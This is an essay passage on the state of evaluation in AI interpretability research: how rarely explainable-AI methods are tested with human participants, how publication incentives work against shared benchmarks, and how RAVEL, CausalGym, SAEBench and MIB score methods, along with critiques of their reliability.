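Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a much lower figure for human evaluation. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Searching these for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" left 253 papers, and three people scored each one. The researchers dropped 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation on people. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

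That division assumes that none of the other 18,000 papers, which the team did not read, ran a human test. The search for human tests required a word like "human" or "user" next to a word like "experiment", "test" or "interview", and "study" was not on the list. The search would therefore have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of test. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that precise criteria are difficult and point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

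Other reviews suggest that 128 is too low. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) searched three databases with terms that included "user study", followed citations, and found 220 such papers. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found 97 at only nine conferences, but still called user evaluations "rather sparse".

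| Review | Where it looked | Period | Papers with human tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus | About ten years | 128 of 18,254 |
| Peters and Carman | Three databases | 2012 to July 2022 | 220 |
| Rong and colleagues | Nine conferences | Five years | 97 |
| Nauta and colleagues | Twelve conferences | 2014 to 2020 | About 69 of 312 |

Even 220 papers would be only 1.2% of 18,254, so human tests seem to be rare in the literature as a whole. But the 0.7% and 22% figures don't show that standards collapsed after 2020, because they describe different groups of papers. Suh and colleagues counted every paper whose title or abstract mentions explainable AI, including some that use explanations to make a scientific discovery and have little reason to run a user study. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method at a leading conference.

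More human studies might not have produced a comparable measure. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some studies asked little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, or compared it with one that was obviously bad. Peters and Carman found that 88% of the 220 papers they read gave no reason for their sample size, and 68% drew conclusions about users or people in general. Another survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), reports that many research groups designed their own evaluation methods. Nauta and colleagues cite earlier papers warning that user studies favour simple explanations.

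### Why a striking example might be enough

A heatmap that highlights a dog's muzzle takes minutes to make, and readers remember it. To make a table of deletion scores, researchers have to run several rival methods, choose what replaces the deleted pixels, and do a lot of computing. If reviewers don't ask for the table, researchers who skip it finish sooner. The next group then has no table to add its own method to, and gets little credit for going back to make one for the earlier methods.

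*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a model by Smaldino and McElreath (2016) in which selection by publication spreads weaker research methods without deliberate misconduct. This habit can spread the same way. If one interpretability group spends a month on each paper and another spends three because it reruns its rivals' methods, the faster group publishes three times as much. Its students get more of the jobs and teach the same habits to students of their own.

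How much of this happens in interpretability is harder to establish. Orgad and colleagues write that conferences can accept a paper purely for its novel method, and that reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". The twelve know the field well, but they did not count how often either happens. They report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Since actionability was the workshop's theme, the figure is weak evidence of what ordinary conferences demand.

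Reviewers' preference for novelty has been measured for machine learning as a whole. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) uses papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. It selects the 100 papers that reviewers agreed were most technically novel and the 100 they agreed were least technically novel, and does the same for empirical novelty. A paper's group predicted the conference's decision in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. The conference almost always rejected papers that all the reviewers thought had little novelty. However, the sample leaves out every paper with middling or disputed ratings. Good papers also tend to be novel, so these figures can't show that novelty makes up for a weak evaluation.

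Evidence from the neighbouring field of software engineering supports the claim that nobody gets credit for rerunning another group's test. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) reports that reviewers there hold replications and negative results to a higher bar than new techniques. One researcher it quotes complained that "too much effort goes into chasing 'new'". *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes judging mechanistic interpretability work partly by running its code. Its checks include whether each block of code runs without error and whether someone could reconstruct the experiment from the plan and the accompanying walkthrough. Such checks would reward work that others can rerun, but a paper could pass all of them with a score that no other group uses.

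Stephen Casper, who led the study that planted Trojans in an image network, criticised the field's evaluation habits in 2023. Orgad and colleagues cite him for the view that weak evaluation holds back practical tools. He complained that researchers often look at a result, say what it seems to mean and treat that hypothesis as a conclusion. Quantitative tests did not always help, because each paper normally used its own, and researchers could choose one that made their method look good. He admitted to relying on proxy measures in a 2021 paper of his own. He also thought that hand-picked examples steer the field towards methods with impressive best cases, although users need to know how a tool performs on average or at its worst.

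To avoid choosing easy targets, Casper searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a very large AI conference, for titles containing "interpretability". He found four and judged that none connected its evaluation to anything of practical value. Four papers are a tiny sample, and his standard was strict, since a paper could test faithfulness carefully and still not meet it. He wanted benchmarks based on useful tasks: predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, controlling it by editing its internals, or replacing it with a simpler system that does the same job.

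### Mainstream machine learning as a test

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that mainstream machine learning has the same bad incentives. Yet image recognition had a shared score through most of the years when interpretability had none. If both fields reward novelty, that can't be the only reason interpretability lacked one.

Orgad and colleagues think interpretability lacks a "forcing function". In mainstream machine learning, they write, "new methods must demonstrate gains on established benchmarks". Someone who proposed a new image classifier in 2015 would have been expected to report its ImageNet error, so researchers who wanted to publish had a reason to lower it. Interpretability reviewers had no equivalent number to ask for, so researchers could instead try to publish a new method, a new metric or a better picture.

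This explanation is partly circular, because the forcing function is the established benchmark, and the question is why interpretability never had one. Incentives may help to explain that in another way. *From Papers to Progress* observes that everyone benefits from better shared infrastructure, but individuals have little reason to build it. Image recognition had organisers who ran a contest every year, and DARPA could pay for common tests and require groups to use them. A student who spent a year building a benchmark for saliency maps would have had no authority to make other groups use it.

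The lack of known answers made benchmarks harder to build, but researchers could already create synthetic data for which they knew what rule a model should follow. Nauta and colleagues list 18 papers that tested explanations this way, yet they found that the community had not agreed on standard metrics. A group that can create its own test needs a reason to use another group's, and publication rewards probably mattered most in that choice.

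The survey also gives some reason to doubt that a general preference for novelty determined how carefully people evaluated their work. All twelve conferences published new methods, but the share of papers that offered only examples as evidence ranged from roughly a fifth to a half. That share also fell over time, although what earns a researcher a job did not obviously change. Reviewers at some conferences may have expected more careful evaluation, and expectations may have risen. The conferences also differ in subject matter, and nobody has tested these possible explanations against each other.

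### Judging research by the decisions it enables

If interpretability has no benchmark of its own, it could use benchmarks from other fields. Orgad and colleagues call a piece of work actionable if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. They grade it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action works. In one of their examples, Agia and colleagues (2025) chose training data for robots using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model. They got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues place the circuit studies by Wang and colleagues and by Conmy and colleagues at the low end of both scales, but call such exploratory work imperative for the field.

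Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", where interpretability methods are compared only with each other. They want comparisons with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little further. For example, a researcher who uses features from a sparse autoencoder to make a model refuse harmful requests would test whether this works better than a carefully written instruction. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark they cite, found that prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering language models, which a ranking of interpretability methods alone could not have shown.

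They also list other tests. Changing the components that an explanation identifies should alter the target behaviour without affecting unrelated behaviours, and the finding should carry over to other models. An explanation meant for users should help them do their own task better than they would without it.

The proposal would make some results comparable. Two groups that both try to reduce harmful answers can report the same refusal rate, even if one works with circuits and the other with learned features. But a doctor's accuracy and a robot's training data have no common unit, so the proposal would produce separate rankings instead of one measure of how well researchers understand networks. Useful explanations can also be unfaithful, so Orgad and colleagues would test faithfulness separately.

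David Bau, another interpretability researcher, has defended curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. In support of his view, Orgad and colleagues point out that studies of induction heads in 2021 and 2022 later influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. Those studies would have scored poorly on a strict test of usefulness in 2022. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want the field to track actionability without requiring every paper to show it at once.

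### What leaderboards distort

Leaderboards also create incentives. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who explained why rewarding measurable tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. Anthropic's tanh penalty shows how this could happen in interpretability. The tanh autoencoders would have moved up a leaderboard based only on the two metrics the team was tracking, although their features were harder to interpret.

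Nauta and colleagues think the most promising research opportunity is to build the metrics into training, so that a network learns to be accurate and easy to explain at the same time. That could produce more useful networks, but it would weaken the metrics as evidence. If researchers train a network to produce explanations that score well on coherence, a high score shows that the training worked, but the explanations may be no more faithful than before.

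Measuring several properties at once reduces this risk, and Nauta and colleagues recommend it, for example with a chart of all twelve. They also expect trade-offs, since a complete explanation is rarely short and a correct one may conflict with what people believe. One method could then score better on correctness and another on compactness, leaving readers to decide which matters more.

Competing on a single accuracy score did limited harm to the ranking of models on ImageNet, which held on new photographs. Saliency researchers had no score that reliable. Leaderboards for the deletion and insertion metrics would have favored different kinds of saliency map, regardless of which kind better reflected what the network was doing.

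## Why shared tests appeared around 2024 and what they changed

OpenXAI opened its leaderboards in 2022, but researchers who study the internals of language models had few shared tests until 2024, when three appeared. Two larger ones followed in 2025.

### What was available by 2024

Researchers can compare two methods fairly only if they run both on the same network. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that before 2012 each study generally built its own network, which other studies did not use. After that, many groups began to study the same large networks, such as AlexNet and later GPT-2. Shared tests probably needed these common networks, but their availability can't explain why the tests appeared in 2024, when GPT-2 was already five years old. That year, Mueller and colleagues found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations, and they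 called for standardized ones. Aaron Mueller later co-led *MIB*, the broadest of the shared tests.

Shared software had improved too. TransformerLens, a code library, gives researchers one way to read and replace the internal values of more than 200 kinds of language model. Auto-Circuit combines two circuit-finding methods, EAP and EAP-IG, with an ablation test on a fixed set of tasks. Both libraries plausibly made shared tests easier to build, but that is an inference. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) write in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that TransformerLens has no standard tasks or scores, that Auto-Circuit covers only models about the size of GPT-2, and that most methods still come as separate code for each paper, with incompatible file formats. They work at Lexsi Labs, whose own toolkit is meant to fill these gaps, so they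 have a reason to emphasise them.

Seth and colleagues also think a practical obstacle has largely confined circuit research to a few standard tasks. Many circuit-finding methods need every prompt paired with an altered one, like the sentences with unrelated names in the indirect object study. Such pairs are easy to get for indirect objects, but researchers have to write them for a new task.

The benchmark papers give a more direct reason for shared tests, which is the number of competing methods. *RAVEL* (2024), by Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, describes "an outpouring of innovative new interpretability methods" that nobody had evaluated systematically, and *MIB* opens with a similar complaint. By then, someone looking for a circuit could choose among ACDC, Subnetwork Probing, EAP and EAP-IG.

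Sparse autoencoders were especially easy to compare, because a researcher can swap one for another without changing the rest of the experiment. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven recent designs. Researchers could also download Gemma Scope, an open collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

Saliency researchers had many rival methods by 2018 and still did not settle on a shared test, so competition between methods can't be the whole explanation either.

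### RAVEL and CausalGym

With RAVEL, researchers test whether a method can find the part of a language model's internal state that carries one fact and nothing else. A method has to supply a way of re-expressing the internal values as features, and a choice of the features that carry, say, a city's country. The researchers then take the values of those features from a prompt about Tokyo and insert them into a prompt about Paris. If the method chose well, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the score averages two parts:

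$$\text{disentanglement} = \frac{\text{cause} + \text{isolation}}{2}$$

Cause measures how often the chosen fact changes as intended, and isolation measures how often the other facts stay the same. A useless method can average 50% on the two. Swapping the entire internal state could score 100% on cause and 0% on isolation, while changing nothing would score 0% on cause and 100% on isolation. An average of 70% is therefore only 20 points above what a useless method can get.

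*RAVEL* compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns from examples which directions in the model's internal state to swap, performed best. The winning version used a training objective that *RAVEL* introduced, so the same researchers had designed both the benchmark and the winner, as in some saliency papers.

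DAS also did very well on *CausalGym* (2024), by Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, which tests methods on grammar. One task concerns words such as "ever", which English allows after "no student has" but not after "the student has". *CausalGym* changes the values that a method picks out and measures how strongly this affects the model's behaviour. A trained method like DAS might learn to force an answer even where the model has no matching feature, so the researchers added control tasks to make the comparison fairer. The *CausalGym* result gives DAS some independent support, though Potts also worked on RAVEL.

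Both benchmarks can score methods without a known mechanism. Researchers need to know in advance only facts such as that Tokyo is in Japan or that "ever" usually needs a negative, and they score methods by whether the model's answers change accordingly. Researchers were already swapping internal values between inputs by 2020, so they could probably have built a test like this several years earlier. Without a known mechanism, they couldn't check an explanation step by step, but they could still have used a common test.

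### SAEBench

A researcher who uses SAEBench submits a trained sparse autoencoder and gets back eight scores.

| Score | What earns a good result |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a layer's own values |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a feature and then use the description to predict which texts activate it |
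| Sparse probing | One feature, or a few, can show whether a text has a known property |
| Absorption | A feature such as "starts with S" responds to all words that start with S, with no unexplained gaps |
| RAVEL | Swapping features changes one fact and leaves others alone |
| Unlearning | Turning down certain features removes knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
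| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deleting the features for one category harms only that category's classifier |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders with 4,000 to 65,000 features and mostly reported results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. This let them rank old and new designs under the same conditions. The original design came last on loss recovered, which is evidence of progress on that measure.

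The other scores gave different rankings. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, led on five of the eight scores at the usual levels of sparsity. They did worse than several rivals on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, the measure that had guided most earlier work. Karvonen and colleagues explain that this measure can mislead because an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active feature, yet reveal nothing about the model.

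Larger dictionaries brought a similar trade-off, generally improving loss recovered and automated interpretability but worsening absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The results also depended on the model. Matryoshka SAEs lost their SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly.

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine SAEBench's eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also found that gains on the usual proxy scores did not reliably lead to better practical performance. A researcher can therefore rank two autoencoders on SAEBench only after deciding what the autoencoders will be used for.

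### Do SAEBench's scores measure quality?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the "de-facto standard" for evaluating sparse autoencoders. Chanin co-authored SAEBench, so he is not a neutral judge of how widely others use it. He audited six of its evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing.

He first scored one autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. From the standard deviation s of the five results, he calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be chance:

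$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor t comes from the usual 95% test for small samples.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer sparse probing, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

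A single run of each of two autoencoders can't distinguish them on TPP unless their scores differ by almost as much as the average score. SAEBench required every score to be reproducible, but fixing the random seed makes a noisy result repeatable without reducing the noise.

Chanin then scored autoencoders at intervals during training. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

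For the last test, he used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, trained 35 autoencoders on it, and measured how closely their learned directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores generally rose with this match, but they reached their maximum early. TPP scores had almost no correlation with it (−0.03) at the standard setting of 10 deleted features. For SCR, the correlation was +0.65 with 10 features deleted but −0.64 with 500, where better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even with 10 deleted, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

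Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, the two new scores that Karvonen and colleagues had introduced. Two of Matryoshka's five leading results came from these scores, so its lead now rests on fewer. Chanin's evidence is limited because his artificial data is built on the assumption that features are directions, he could not use that data to test RAVEL or automated interpretability, and he compared scores during training on only one language model.

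The remaining scores often disagree when the autoencoders are similar. Chanin measured the correlation between the rankings from pairs of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders but 0.08 for four variants of one design. For several scores, the best variant changed with the random seed used in training. Researchers usually improve autoencoders through small variations like these, so SAEBench gives the least guidance on the comparisons they make most often. By contrast, ImageNet's three early error rates all ranked the entries in the same order.

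### MIB

MIB has a public leaderboard for each of the two kinds of method it covers. Researchers send their results to a server, which scores them on hidden test questions, as ImageNet's did. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, and a small model with a planted circuit, inspired by InterpBench. Some pairings of model and task don't make sense. For example, GPT-2 small answers only 3% of the science questions correctly, so there is little successful behaviour to explain.

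In the circuit track, a method has to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. *MIB* accepts the argument by Miller and colleagues that the replacement values largely define the task, so its researchers fixed the altered prompts for everyone. They also fixed a way to count size, in which including a whole component means including every connection that leaves it. Each circuit C gets a faithfulness value:

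$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The researchers then combine the values for all sizes, where k is the proportion of connections kept:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

A high CPR means that a method's circuits perform the task well, while a low CMD means that they behave like the full model. Suppose one method's circuits recover about 80% of the model's performance at nearly every size and another's recover 120%. The second method has the higher CPR, about 1.2 versus 0.8, but both have a CMD of about 0.2.

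Earlier studies had often mixed two aims, finding what helps a model do a task and explaining everything the model does. In the indirect object study, a circuit without the heads that work against the right answer recovered more of the logit difference than a fuller circuit. Leaving those heads out makes sense for the first aim but not for the second.

The table gives some of the CMD results. The last column shows how well each method found the planted circuit's connections, where 0.5 is chance, as on InterpBench.

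| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects (lower is better) | Llama-3.1, hard science (lower is better) | Planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
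| EAP-IG, varying internal values | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Many circuit papers had used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, but four methods were almost tied on it and separated clearly only on other models. The task in GPT-2 small may therefore have been too easy to show which methods were better. The version of EAP-IG that varies inputs did best on average across all tasks, but slightly worse than plain EAP on the planted circuit. Patching each connection did worse than chance on that circuit, perhaps partly because the method is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples.

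The scoring rule also favours methods that search in the same way as the benchmark tests them. On GPT-2 small, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.03 (lower is better) with values from altered prompts and 0.29 with averages. On the planted circuit, the only part of MIB with an answer key, averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better). One planted model is weak evidence, but the result does not establish that the CMD ranking reflects how accurately methods find the true circuit.

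In the other track, a method has to locate a variable from a proposed algorithm inside the model. For 17 + 25, the variable might be the 1 that a person carries. While the model works on 17 + 25, the researchers replace the values of the features the method picked with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method found the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is usually the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

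DAS had the best results overall, which is unsurprising because its training maximises this very score. *MIB* treats it as a ceiling for methods that learn without such help. The ranking can also depend on how researchers summarise the layers. These are the scores for locating the answer to the easier science questions in Gemma-2:

| What the researchers swap | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
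| Directions found by DAS | 88% | 94% |
| Selected neurons | 82% | 99% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 70% | 89% |
| All the values at once | 63% | 100% |

Swapping everything ranks first in one column and last in the other because it works perfectly in some layer but can't separate the answer from anything else stored there. Selected neurons matched or beat autoencoder features on most of these tests, and other simple baselines beat autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks.

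On addition, the methods performed at chance in Gemma-2 and only a little better in Llama-3.1. The researchers suggest that these models may have no "carry the 1" variable, or may represent it in a form the methods can't find. This is quite possible, since Anthropic describes Claude as adding along two parallel paths instead of using the schoolbook method. The answer key in this track is a hypothesis about the model, so a low score may reflect a poor method or a wrong hypothesis.

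### Scores that can't yet show a trend

RAVEL, the oldest of these benchmarks, was less than three years old by October 2026, but its scores already meant different things in different papers. A Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma-2 scores about 71% on it in Chanin's audit, while features from the same collection, in the same model, score between 49% and 64% in *MIB*. Chanin's figure averages cause and isolation at one layer. The *MIB* figures are shares of correct swaps for facts about cities, averaged over layers. The original RAVEL results were for a different model, Llama2-7B.

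After SAEBench was published, its maintainers added a version of its sparse probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. When the classifier can use five features, the same autoencoder scores 0.852 on the old version and 0.800 on the new one. When it can use only one, the score rises from 0.722 on the old version to 0.763 on the new one. The new version is more reliable, but differences between scores on the two versions don't show progress or decline.

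Researchers can instead run old methods on new tests, as Karvonen and colleagues did with autoencoder designs. On indirect objects in Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG improved the score from the older EAP's 0.15 to 0.02 or better. The MIB researchers say results like these make them more confident of real progress. That seems fair for this task, but on the harder science questions EAP did better than both versions of EAP-IG.

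Shared tests haven't stopped researchers from choosing their own measures. In 2026 Khadka still scored circuits on his own scale, and Geng and colleagues found that the usual faithfulness score often ranks the behaviourally worse circuit higher. Seth and colleagues report that numbers still can't be compared across papers because each paper's code ablates differently.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise finds that the field lacks widely accepted benchmarks and evaluation standards. Researchers judge autoencoders by reconstruction and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal state to change what it does) by the change in behaviour. All three can be used to steer a model, but they are scored on different measures. The survey's five proposed dimensions would not fix this on their own. For completeness, it recommends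 loss recovered for autoencoders and behavioural coverage for circuits, among other measures, so a score of 0.9 for an autoencoder would not be comparable to 0.9 for a circuit. The survey presents its framework as a starting point and warns that running all five evaluations could take too many resources for large studies.

Most of these benchmarks gave researchers a common scoring rule but no known mechanism to check their explanations against, so they can't show what effect fully known mechanisms would have had. They do show that researchers can share a test and still disagree about aims. SAEBench has become popular among people who build sparse autoencoders, but they still have to choose between its eight scores.

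Some researchers who build benchmarks are also content with a varied field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wanted more theory and more practical successes, and could not yet point to a case where interpretability had made AI safer. But he basically wanted the field to continue in the same "creative, chaotic way", with careful theory alongside wild experiments. Someone with that view can design a benchmark without expecting every later paper to report its score.
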